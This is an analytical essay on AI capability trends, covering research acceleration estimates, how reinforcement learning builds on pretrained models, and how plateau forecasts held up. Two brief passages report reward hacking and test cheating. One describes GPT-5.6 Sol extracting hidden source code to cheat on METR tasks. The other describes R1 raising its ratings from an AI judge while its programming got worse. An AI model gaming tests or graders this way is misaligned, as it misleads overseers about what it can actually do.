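*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* gives a more ordinary reason for the model's strength, which is that it has a new, large base model. The notes also connect this with its better recall of facts. Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, is consistent with this explanation. In a statement quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of the jump, Anthropic puts Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above its earlier trend. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the trend. If better research methods had sped up all of Anthropic's work, Opus 4.7 should have been well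 above it too. But this is weak evidence, because Opus 4.7 may simply have been a cheaper model to train and run.

Some of Anthropic's acceleration may also have come from catching up. In Epoch AI's public scores, the company's best model gained about 14 points a year between June 2024 and November 2025, and about 23 points a year from then until June 2026. At the start of the faster period it was 3 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and by the end it was in the lead. The best score from any company rose about 17 points a year over roughly the same months, much closer to the existing trend.

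In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Within a few months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

Mowshowitz also describes METR's investigation, which had unusual access to Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. It also makes the data harder to explain as a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, which is still a plausible reading of the released models alone.

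Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Whether it has depends on how much of the doubling AI accounts for. If AI caused just over half of the increase, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.5, short of the doubling Anthropic tested for with Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because the published report leaves out some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions.

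OpenAI's *Research acceleration* says that people remain central to AI development, even though its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says that OpenAI's results on its own research tasks improved much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would suggest. If so, part of the acceleration on benchmarks has not yet reached the work that would speed up research.

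The highest score from any company may be rising faster again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in the autumn. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out, gives about 168 for early November, with the top of the 90% interval at about 174. One score at the top of that range could be a lucky result, a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

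## What reinforcement learning adds to a model that is already trained

Reasoning training probably helped speed up AI progress from 2024, but it always starts from a pretrained model. It might teach that model new ways to solve problems, or only make it use its best existing methods more often. If it mostly draws out existing ability, then much of what reasoning models can do comes from pretraining, and the gains from reasoning training should shrink as less of that ability is left to draw out.

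### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek released an experimental model called R1-Zero alongside R1. It applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained base of its V3 model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each question. The prompt tells it to reason first and then answer.
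2. A program scores the answers by fixed rules. It checks a mathematical answer against the known solution, runs code on test cases, and gives credit for using the required format.
3. An algorithm called GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for that question.
4. GRPO adjusts the model's parameters to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on each answer's advantage:

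advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. PPO, the older algorithm, usually needs a second network about as large as the model to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need this second network.

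If all 16 answers are wrong, none beats the average, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. For a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is under 0.02%. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, generating 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its average score on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it used words such as "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often as at the start. DeepSeek noted that use of the word "wait" rose suddenly after about step 8,000, which it took as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its work. But DeepSeek had doubled the maximum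 answer length at step 8,200, which it says made both answer length and performance jump. The longer limit may also have contributed to the change in vocabulary.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at general writing. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the V3 base and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The table gives scores at each stage on the AIME, IF-Eval (a test of following instructions), and AlpacaEval (in which an AI judge compares answers).

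| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 scored only 2 points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME, so reinforcement learning was enough to produce nearly all of R1's mathematical performance. The other training stages mattered much more for making R1 useful to the public.

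### The price of the reinforcement stage

Applying reinforcement learning cost far less than training the base model. The table combines DeepSeek's figures for R1 with those in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Both sets of figures are based on a rental price of $2 an hour per Nvidia H800 chip.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
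| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero cost about 3.6% as much to train as its base model. Training R1-Zero and R1 together cost $294,000, well below the roughly $1 million that Epoch AI had estimated for R1. Reinforcement learning was also inexpensive for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $530,000 for that stage, which used 512 H800s for three weeks.

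These figures leave out most of the compute used in discovery. The V3 total excludes earlier research and ablations, and the R1 table counts only H800 time, although DeepSeek first tried the method on a smaller model with older A100 chips. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives some idea of how much is missing. The model's developers ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. For fine-tuning alone, they tried four learning rates, running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. This took about 37,000 GPU-hours, a quarter of DeepSeek's total for both reasoning models.

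### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning creates new ability by comparing models before and after it. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model's chance of success on each attempt is p, its chance of solving the problem within k attempts is:

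pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time would almost always fail an ordinary test, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Checking for any success across many attempts can therefore detect abilities that a model rarely uses.

In one experiment, Yue's group trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 new problems from the same collection.

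| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt score but reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. For example, if training raised a model's success rate on one problem from 10% to 90% but lowered it on another from 2% to zero, the average would rise from 6% to 45%. However, the model could no longer solve the second problem, which the base model would almost certainly solve within 256 attempts.

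Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in larger Qwen models, a Llama model from Meta, and tests of programming and visual reasoning. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

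Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, the group removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, then read its successful solutions to the hardest remaining ones. Five of the six problems they could judge had at least one valid solution. The sample is small, but the programming results support the finding, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

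This is good evidence that the training in these experiments mostly made existing solutions more likely. Still, making occasional successes frequent is a real gain. A mathematician with an automatic checker can find the one correct answer among 256, but most users have no checker and need the first answer to be right.

Distillation, in which a model trains on another model's answers, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the model learned new reasoning patterns from R1. However, R1 started from a far larger base model, so some of those patterns may have come from R1's pretraining rather than its reinforcement learning.

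### Random rewards and small sets of examples

DeepSeek also credits pretraining with much of R1-Zero's success. V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which *DeepSeek-R1* says exposed the model to a significant volume of reasoning. The text also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately. The version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that developers need hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute to bring it out.

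In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that even random rewards improved some families of models, though not others. A random reward cannot teach a model which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from the model's existing tendencies. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) interpret the result as training that amplifies behaviour learned in pretraining. This would help models whose existing behaviour suits mathematics and do little for others.

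Random rewards are therefore a useful control. Suppose correct rewards raise a score by 20 points and random rewards raise it by 15. A developer who tried only the correct rewards would credit them with all 20 points, although their correctness added only 5. The result is also a reason for caution about Yue's experiments, because most of them used Qwen models, and other researchers have found that Qwen2.5 reasons unusually well even before reinforcement learning.

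Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can also bring out a lot of ability. The first stage of R1 used only a few thousand, yet the resulting model scored 59.0% on the AIME, compared with 15.6% for the base model. Two other projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, produced strong mathematical reasoning with even smaller sets. So few examples are more likely to teach a model to work through problems at length with knowledge it already has than to teach it mathematics from scratch. But this doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, since developers often get such worked solutions from a model that has already been trained to reason.

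### Longer training

Yue's experiments may have been too short to produce new abilities. A run of 450 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight answers per question, produces about 460,000 answers. That is less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total, and the model was much smaller. Increasing the number of answers per question from eight to 32 slightly improved the trained model's results when it was allowed many attempts, but the base model still did better. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained in a much larger run would overtake the base model.

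*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. Longer training alone is unlikely to be enough, because in Yue's experiment the number of solvable problems fell as training continued. The choice of problems probably matters too.

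It is also difficult to say when an ability counts as new. Suppose a solution takes five steps in a row, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution once in 100,000 attempts on average, so a test with 256 attempts will almost certainly miss it. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 80%, the model will solve the full problem about a third of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it could not solve the whole problem. People may therefore agree about everything the model can do and still disagree about whether to call the ability new or latent.

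### Choosing a method and getting better at it

Released models are trained on too much text for anyone to list the methods they have already learned, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues invented a task. They gave the numbers 0 to 10 shuffled labels, made the arithmetic wrap around after 10, and asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems in this system. In evaluation problems, the model starts from a known number and applies a series of operations. In inversion problems, it is given the result and has to find the starting number.

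They then fine-tuned the model to use forward reasoning, backward reasoning, or both. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation, while backward reasoning undoes them from the end, which suits inversion. The fine-tuning problems had two to five operations. The reinforcement learning used harder problems with six to nine, and the table shows accuracy on problems of that length.

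| Strategies taught | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model that knew both strategies chose between them almost at random. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it learned to match the strategy to the problem. The other two models each knew only one strategy, and neither invented the other. The backward-only model did become much better at using its strategy, improving from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems.

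Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that selecting strategies was the largest source of improvement in their experiments. A rough calculation from the accuracies of the single-strategy models supports this conclusion. It estimates the overall score of a model that chooses strategies either at random or always correctly, using its skill at each strategy either before or after reinforcement learning.

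| Skill at each strategy | Random choice | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41% | 70% |
| After reinforcement learning | 55% | 98% |

Better selection adds more than better skill in either order. If selection improves first, it adds 29 points and skill then adds 28. If skill improves first, it adds 14 points and selection then adds 43.

Harder practice problems were also essential. When the group used reinforcement learning on problems with only two to five operations, the model with both strategies reached just 60.0% on longer problems. Both single-strategy models got worse.

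In a further test, models had to solve chains of three to five linked problems. Reinforcement learning helped if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not if it had included only single problems. That conflicts with work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it had learned separately.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can produce a very large gain without adding a new strategy. It is weaker evidence that larger models never discover new strategies through it, because the task was artificial and offered only two main strategies, and the group trained just three models of each kind. Krishnamurthy and colleagues accept that new abilities seem to emerge from continued training on challenging problems.

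### Higher ceilings and faster climbs

A change to the training method can raise the score that a model eventually reaches or only help it get there sooner. Short experiments can confuse the two. Suppose two methods both start at a score of 20 and follow this curve:

score = 20 + (ceiling − 20) × C ÷ (C + H)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and H is the compute needed to get halfway to the ceiling. The fast method has a ceiling of 60 and an H of 100 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 70 and an H of 400 GPU-hours.

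| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 30 |
| 400 | 52 | 45 |
| 1,600 | 58 | 60 |
| 6,400 | 59 | 67 |

A laboratory that stopped at 400 GPU-hours would choose the method with the lower performance ceiling. The 2025 ScaleRL study examined this problem by fitting S-shaped curves to reinforcement learning runs. It found that some training choices changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how efficiently a run approached it.

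DeepSeek's longer answer limit plausibly raised the ceiling, since R1-Zero improved sharply when it could reason for longer. The choice of algorithm mattered less in Yue's comparison, where six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, produced single-attempt scores between 23.8% and 28.1% on the new problems. Those runs were too short to show whether the algorithms have different ceilings.

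A model can also keep improving on its training questions after it has nearly stopped improving on others. Between steps 150 and 450 of Yue's experiment, the model's score on its training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. Its score rose by only 3 points on new questions from the same collection and by 2 on a separate mathematics test. More compute would have kept raising the training score, but the model probably needed different training problems to improve much more on the other two tests.

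### Many environments under one name

Developers now put much of their effort into building task environments, which are sets of tasks for a model to practise on, together with any tools it needs and a way to score its work. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an opinion essay, argues that building these environments one at a time has become a major source of AI progress. It cites Mechanize, a company that sells them, which describes each environment as a week's work by one engineer to fix a single observed failure in a leading model. It also quotes Zhengdong Wang, who says that larger models used to bring bundles of capabilities but "now we put in the work to unlock each one".

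If this is right, "reinforcement learning" covers hundreds or thousands of environments, each a separate input. An experiment that removed the whole stage would measure their combined effect, but it couldn't show which environments mattered or whether the next one would help. Progress should also be fairly steady, because each environment fixes a small weakness. Building a thousand environments at one engineer-week each would take one person about 20 years.

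R1 offers some support for this account. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because checking the work took too long, and R1 was not much better than V3 at those tasks. R1 also couldn't use search engines or calculators. DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version because it thought a suitable training environment would be easy to build.

Reed goes further and doubts that practice in one area helps much in others, though he admits he may be mischaracterising reinforcement learning. The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found fairly broad gains across benchmarks. In Yue's experiment, practice on one collection of mathematics problems raised the score on the separate test from 34.5% to 74.4% in the first 150 steps. Some of that gain may have come from learning to present answers correctly, and the practice problems and the test were both in mathematics,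 so the result is weak evidence about transfer to a different kind of work.

A new environment also needs a scoring method that the model can't exploit. For general requests, DeepSeek had to use a second AI model to rate R1's answers. DeepSeek found that R1 could learn to earn higher ratings while becoming worse at programming problems, so it used those ratings in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

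## Forecasts built on a single cause, and how they fared

If reasoning training caused much of the faster progress since 2024, forecasters might still draw different conclusions about what comes next. One might expect progress to slow once developers have exhausted the gains from reasoning training. Another might expect a breakthrough of similar size within a few years, because new breakthroughs have always arrived in the past. A third might name a component that today's systems lack and expect progress to stall until somebody finds it.

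A single-cause explanation of past gains could be correct and still lead to a wrong forecast. Forecasting a slowdown requires knowing how much improvement a component has left and how fast developers are using it up. Forecasting another breakthrough requires some idea of how often breakthroughs happen. Forecasting a stall requires showing that nothing already available can do the missing component's job.

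### A ceiling of about three and a half hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that progress might soon level off. They used METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. METR fits an exponential curve to such data, which means that the horizon keeps doubling at regular intervals. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve instead:

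time horizon = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−(a × date + b)))

This curve rises faster and faster until its inflection point, at half its ceiling, and then rises more slowly. The best fit put that point at 6 June 2025, so the fastest growth would already have been over.

The paper gives no figure for the ceiling, but METR's results from around that date provide a rough one. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of short forum posts, lists METR's estimates at the time as 92 minutes for o3 (April 2025), 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 (July) and 137 minutes for GPT-5 (August). A straight line between o3 and Grok 4 gives about 103 minutes for early June. The ceiling would then be twice that, or about 206 minutes.

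| Model | METR published its estimate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The figure for Astra comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays The Information's account of METR's latest update. METR had already published an estimate for Opus 4.5 that was above the ceiling before Ge's paper came out.

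METR's later measurements are much less precise than its earlier ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR (2026) also found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol could range from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, which included extracting hidden source code that gave away an answer.

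Despite these problems, the ceiling is still too low, because even the lowest of these figures is above three and a half hours. Ge and colleagues also used results from METR's older task set, but that makes little difference, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on its new set, the results generally stayed within the old intervals.

The forecast failed partly because it is hard to tell from early data where an S-curve will level off. Suppose an exponential trend has reached 32 minutes. An S-curve that began on the same path would now be at 31.0 minutes if its ceiling were 1,000 minutes, and at 31.9 if its ceiling were 10,000. A measurement error of 3% could therefore change the estimated ceiling tenfold, and the error on a single model is usually far larger. METR gives this and the lack of any sign that growth is slowing as reasons for not fitting such curves.

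Ge and colleagues also minimised squared error in minutes, so missing GPT-5's horizon by 20 minutes counted 400 times as much as missing GPT-4's by one minute, although the second error is larger in proportion. The handful of models from 2025 therefore largely determined the curve's shape, and almost any curve looks straight over a few months. By this measure, the S-curve fitted far better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. However, METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison is unfair.

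### Separate curves for base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two causes:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term covers pretraining and ordinary post-training, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Each term follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The two are multiplied because reasoning training needs a good base model and makes that model more useful.

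In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The group interprets this to mean that reasoning training took over just as gains from older methods were running out, so total progress kept looking exponential. Without another breakthrough on the same scale, progress would level off.

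This version is harder to refute because its forecast stays close to METR's long-run trend until July 2026, but it still implies a rough ceiling. GPT-5's horizon was 2.3 hours in August 2025, and doubling it every seven months gives about 7 hours by July 2026. The reasoning curve would then be about halfway up, so the rest of its rise could at most double the total, to about 14 hours. The base curve might add a little more.

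Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours is too close to that limit, and too uncertain, to show whether the forecast was wrong. Astra's horizon of around 40 hours is much stronger evidence against the forecast, especially because METR had added longer tasks by then. Opus 4.6 had also reached 12 hours by February, when both the forecasting model and METR's seven-month doubling time implied less than 5 hours.

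There is also some direct evidence that base ability has not levelled off. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models do on 43 benchmarks without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and the time horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Reasoning training may also improve the answers a model gives without writing out its reasoning, so the test does not measure the base model alone. But a plateau that began in late 2024 should have been visible in these results by now.

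The forecast of an early plateau has failed on METR's measure. Ge and colleagues said they were not offering a rigorous forecast and only wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They were right that 15 data points can't distinguish exponential growth from a plateau, but that uncertainty applies equally to their own curves.

### When reinforcement learning runs short of compute

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025) gave a better reason to expect a slowdown, based on a limit that could be estimated in advance. Reasoning training initially used very little compute, so companies could scale it up much faster than their total training compute. Once it took up a large share of the total, the two would have to grow at the same rate. Epoch AI thought this might happen within about a year.

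Suppose a company uses 1% as much compute for reasoning training as for everything else, and increases its reasoning compute tenfold every four months, about the time between the releases of o1 and o3. If total compute grows fourfold a year, reasoning training catches up with everything else in about ten months. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain, reasoning training contributes three such gains a year before that point and only 0.6 a year afterwards. Progress would continue, but a large part of it would be five times slower.

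Epoch AI's scores for record-setting models provide a simple test. The table splits the time from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 into three periods of about seven months.

| Period | Rise in the best ECI score | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to April 2025 | 10.4 points | 17.6 |
| April to November 2025 | 6.0 points | 10.1 |
| November 2025 to June 2026 | 9.4 points | 16.9 |

Measured progress slowed in the months after Epoch AI's warning, and in November 2025 the forecast might have seemed to be coming true, but progress then recovered. The slowdown may not have been real, because the scores at the start and end of that period are uncertain by a point or two in either direction. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских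 задач* (2026).

An independent forecaster made a similar prediction in early 2026. Time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and the forecaster expected the slower pace to return during 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Even if the speed-up were temporary, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make horizons about ten times longer. Faisal gives the doubling time in METR's November update as 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not arrived by then, though it could still come in 2027.

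Toby Ord's forecast also can't be judged yet. He attributes much of the recent growth to models that spend more compute on each answer, and expects noticeable slowing from 2027. This limit differs from Epoch AI's because a company pays for training once but pays for long answers every time somebody uses the model. The company may be able to afford a tenfold increase in reasoning when each answer costs a cent, but not when each costs a hundred dollars.

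It is hard to say why the slowdown has not come, because companies don't publish how they divide their compute. Reinforcement learning may not have reached its limit yet, in which case the forecast would only be early. Or it may have reached its limit while something else improved, such as the larger base model behind Mythos Preview. The forecast would then be right about the limit but wrong about total progress.

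The supply of suitable tasks may also limit progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still do worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Such work is hard to score automatically, so gains from reinforcement learning could fade there while benchmark scores keep rising.

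### How separate breakthroughs can produce a steady trend

Each component's contribution may level off even if total progress doesn't. Suppose three components each contribute at most 20 points to a score. Each contribution follows an S-curve, and the curves' halfway points are two years apart.

| Year | First component | Second component | Third component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
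| 3 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 40 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 58 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The total rises by ten points a year from year 2 to year 6. A forecaster in year 4 who knew that the first component was exhausted might expect progress to slow, and would be wrong for the next two years. Another forecaster, extending the straight line in year 6, would expect 70 points in year 8, but the total would be 60. That forecast would have been right if a fourth component had been at its halfway point in year 8.

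Ge and colleagues prove a related result for components that multiply. They take k S-curves, each rising to a maximum of 1, with inflection points spaced evenly at a distance α. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially. After the last, it stays between a quarter and 1. In between, at time x, it is roughly:

exp(−(α ÷ 2) × (k − x ÷ α)²)

This formula implies a growth rate of about k − x ÷ α, which falls as one curve after another levels off. With five curves, growth at the beginning is about five times as fast as when only one is still rising. If the list of components is fixed, growth therefore slows gradually, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. METR's doubling times have become shorter, so new components would have to keep joining the list, or later ones would have to be larger or arrive faster.

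### Extrapolating the total or counting breakthroughs

A forecaster can extend the overall trend, which assumes that new components will keep arriving, or try to predict when each one will come. Predicting arrivals requires numbers that nobody has. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate, and only the transformer and reasoning training count, then two breakthroughs in the eight years from 2017 to 2024 imply about a 39% chance of at least one in any two-year period. Counting Chinchilla scaling and training on human ratings as well makes four, which raises the chance to 63%. The forecaster would also need to know how large the next breakthrough will be and how long its gains will last.

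Breakthroughs probably don't arrive at random. When one method's gains fade, companies have a strong reason to move researchers and chips to the next most promising one. Those shifts would make total progress steadier than one would expect from counting individual discoveries.

Extending the total is also difficult because forecasters must choose which period to extend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her central estimate to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, since Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Astra's figure of about 40 hours is at the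 top of her original range.

Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 13 hours, and the faster recent trend of doubling every four months would have raised it to about 25. The second forecast is closer, but both are too low, although METR's change of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

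Given this record, it seems best to start from the recent total and depart from it only when some input has a known limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double the model's speed. No comparable figure exists for reasoning training as a whole.

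The next large cause could be AI systems that do AI research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much such systems would have to help for progress to keep speeding up without any growth in staff or chips. Using their best estimates for the other quantities, each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points its models had gained since early 2025, and even that is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect has been growing, so it could cross the 15% threshold later.

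Even then, progress might speed up only briefly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and no further improvement can bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. In a single run, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. People improved the same code more slowly, at around $2,500 for each 1% gain, but their returns diminished less.

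### Continual learning

In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models lack continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. A new employee may be of little use at first, but after six months they know the business and its customers and have learned from their mistakes. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release, so it starts each task with the same abilities. Patel thought there was a 50% chance that an AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and gave the same odds that one could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. He also expected models to suddenly become much more valuable once someone solved continual learning.

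Patel forecast slow change in the workplace, so rising benchmark scores don't refute him. METR says its time horizons are closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do than to what an experienced employee who knows the project could do. The measure therefore leaves out most of what people learn on the job.

Results from real work are less impressive. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. METR's update suggests that a leading model succeeds half the time on benchmark tasks several times that long. Naam argues from such figures that benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can manage. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment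 over the past three years.

One would expect this if Patel were right, but other explanations fit too. Real tasks often have vague goals, and many firms have been slow to adopt AI. OpenAI's staff may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

Developers have found partial substitutes for continual learning, such as the preserved reasoning and summaries that helped GPT-6 Astra with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. These methods help a model learn within a task, but it is unclear how well they extend to months of work for the same employer.

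A fair test would be to give two copies of a system the same job for several months and wipe one copy's records every night. If the other copy improved as a new employee does, it would have the ability Patel described, even if its parameters never changed. Without an agreed test like this, supporters and sceptics could disagree over whether any improvement in models' memory meant that continual learning had arrived.

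The dates Patel gave are still in the future, so his forecast can't be judged yet. The missing component might also be unusually hard for AI systems to find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing research could become very good at raising benchmark scores while contributing little to breakthroughs that help models learn in new environments. But they add that such a system, while looking for something else, might discover a way for models to update their parameters during use.

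### World models

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years and helped invent convolutional networks, thinks language models lack an adequate world model, meaning an internal model of how a situation works that an AI could use to predict the effects of its actions and plan. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data by predicting its important features rather than every pixel or word. In his view, scaling up text prediction will not lead to human-level intelligence.

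Some of his more specific predictions have failed. In January 2022, he predicted that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn from text alone that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explained this. Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year.

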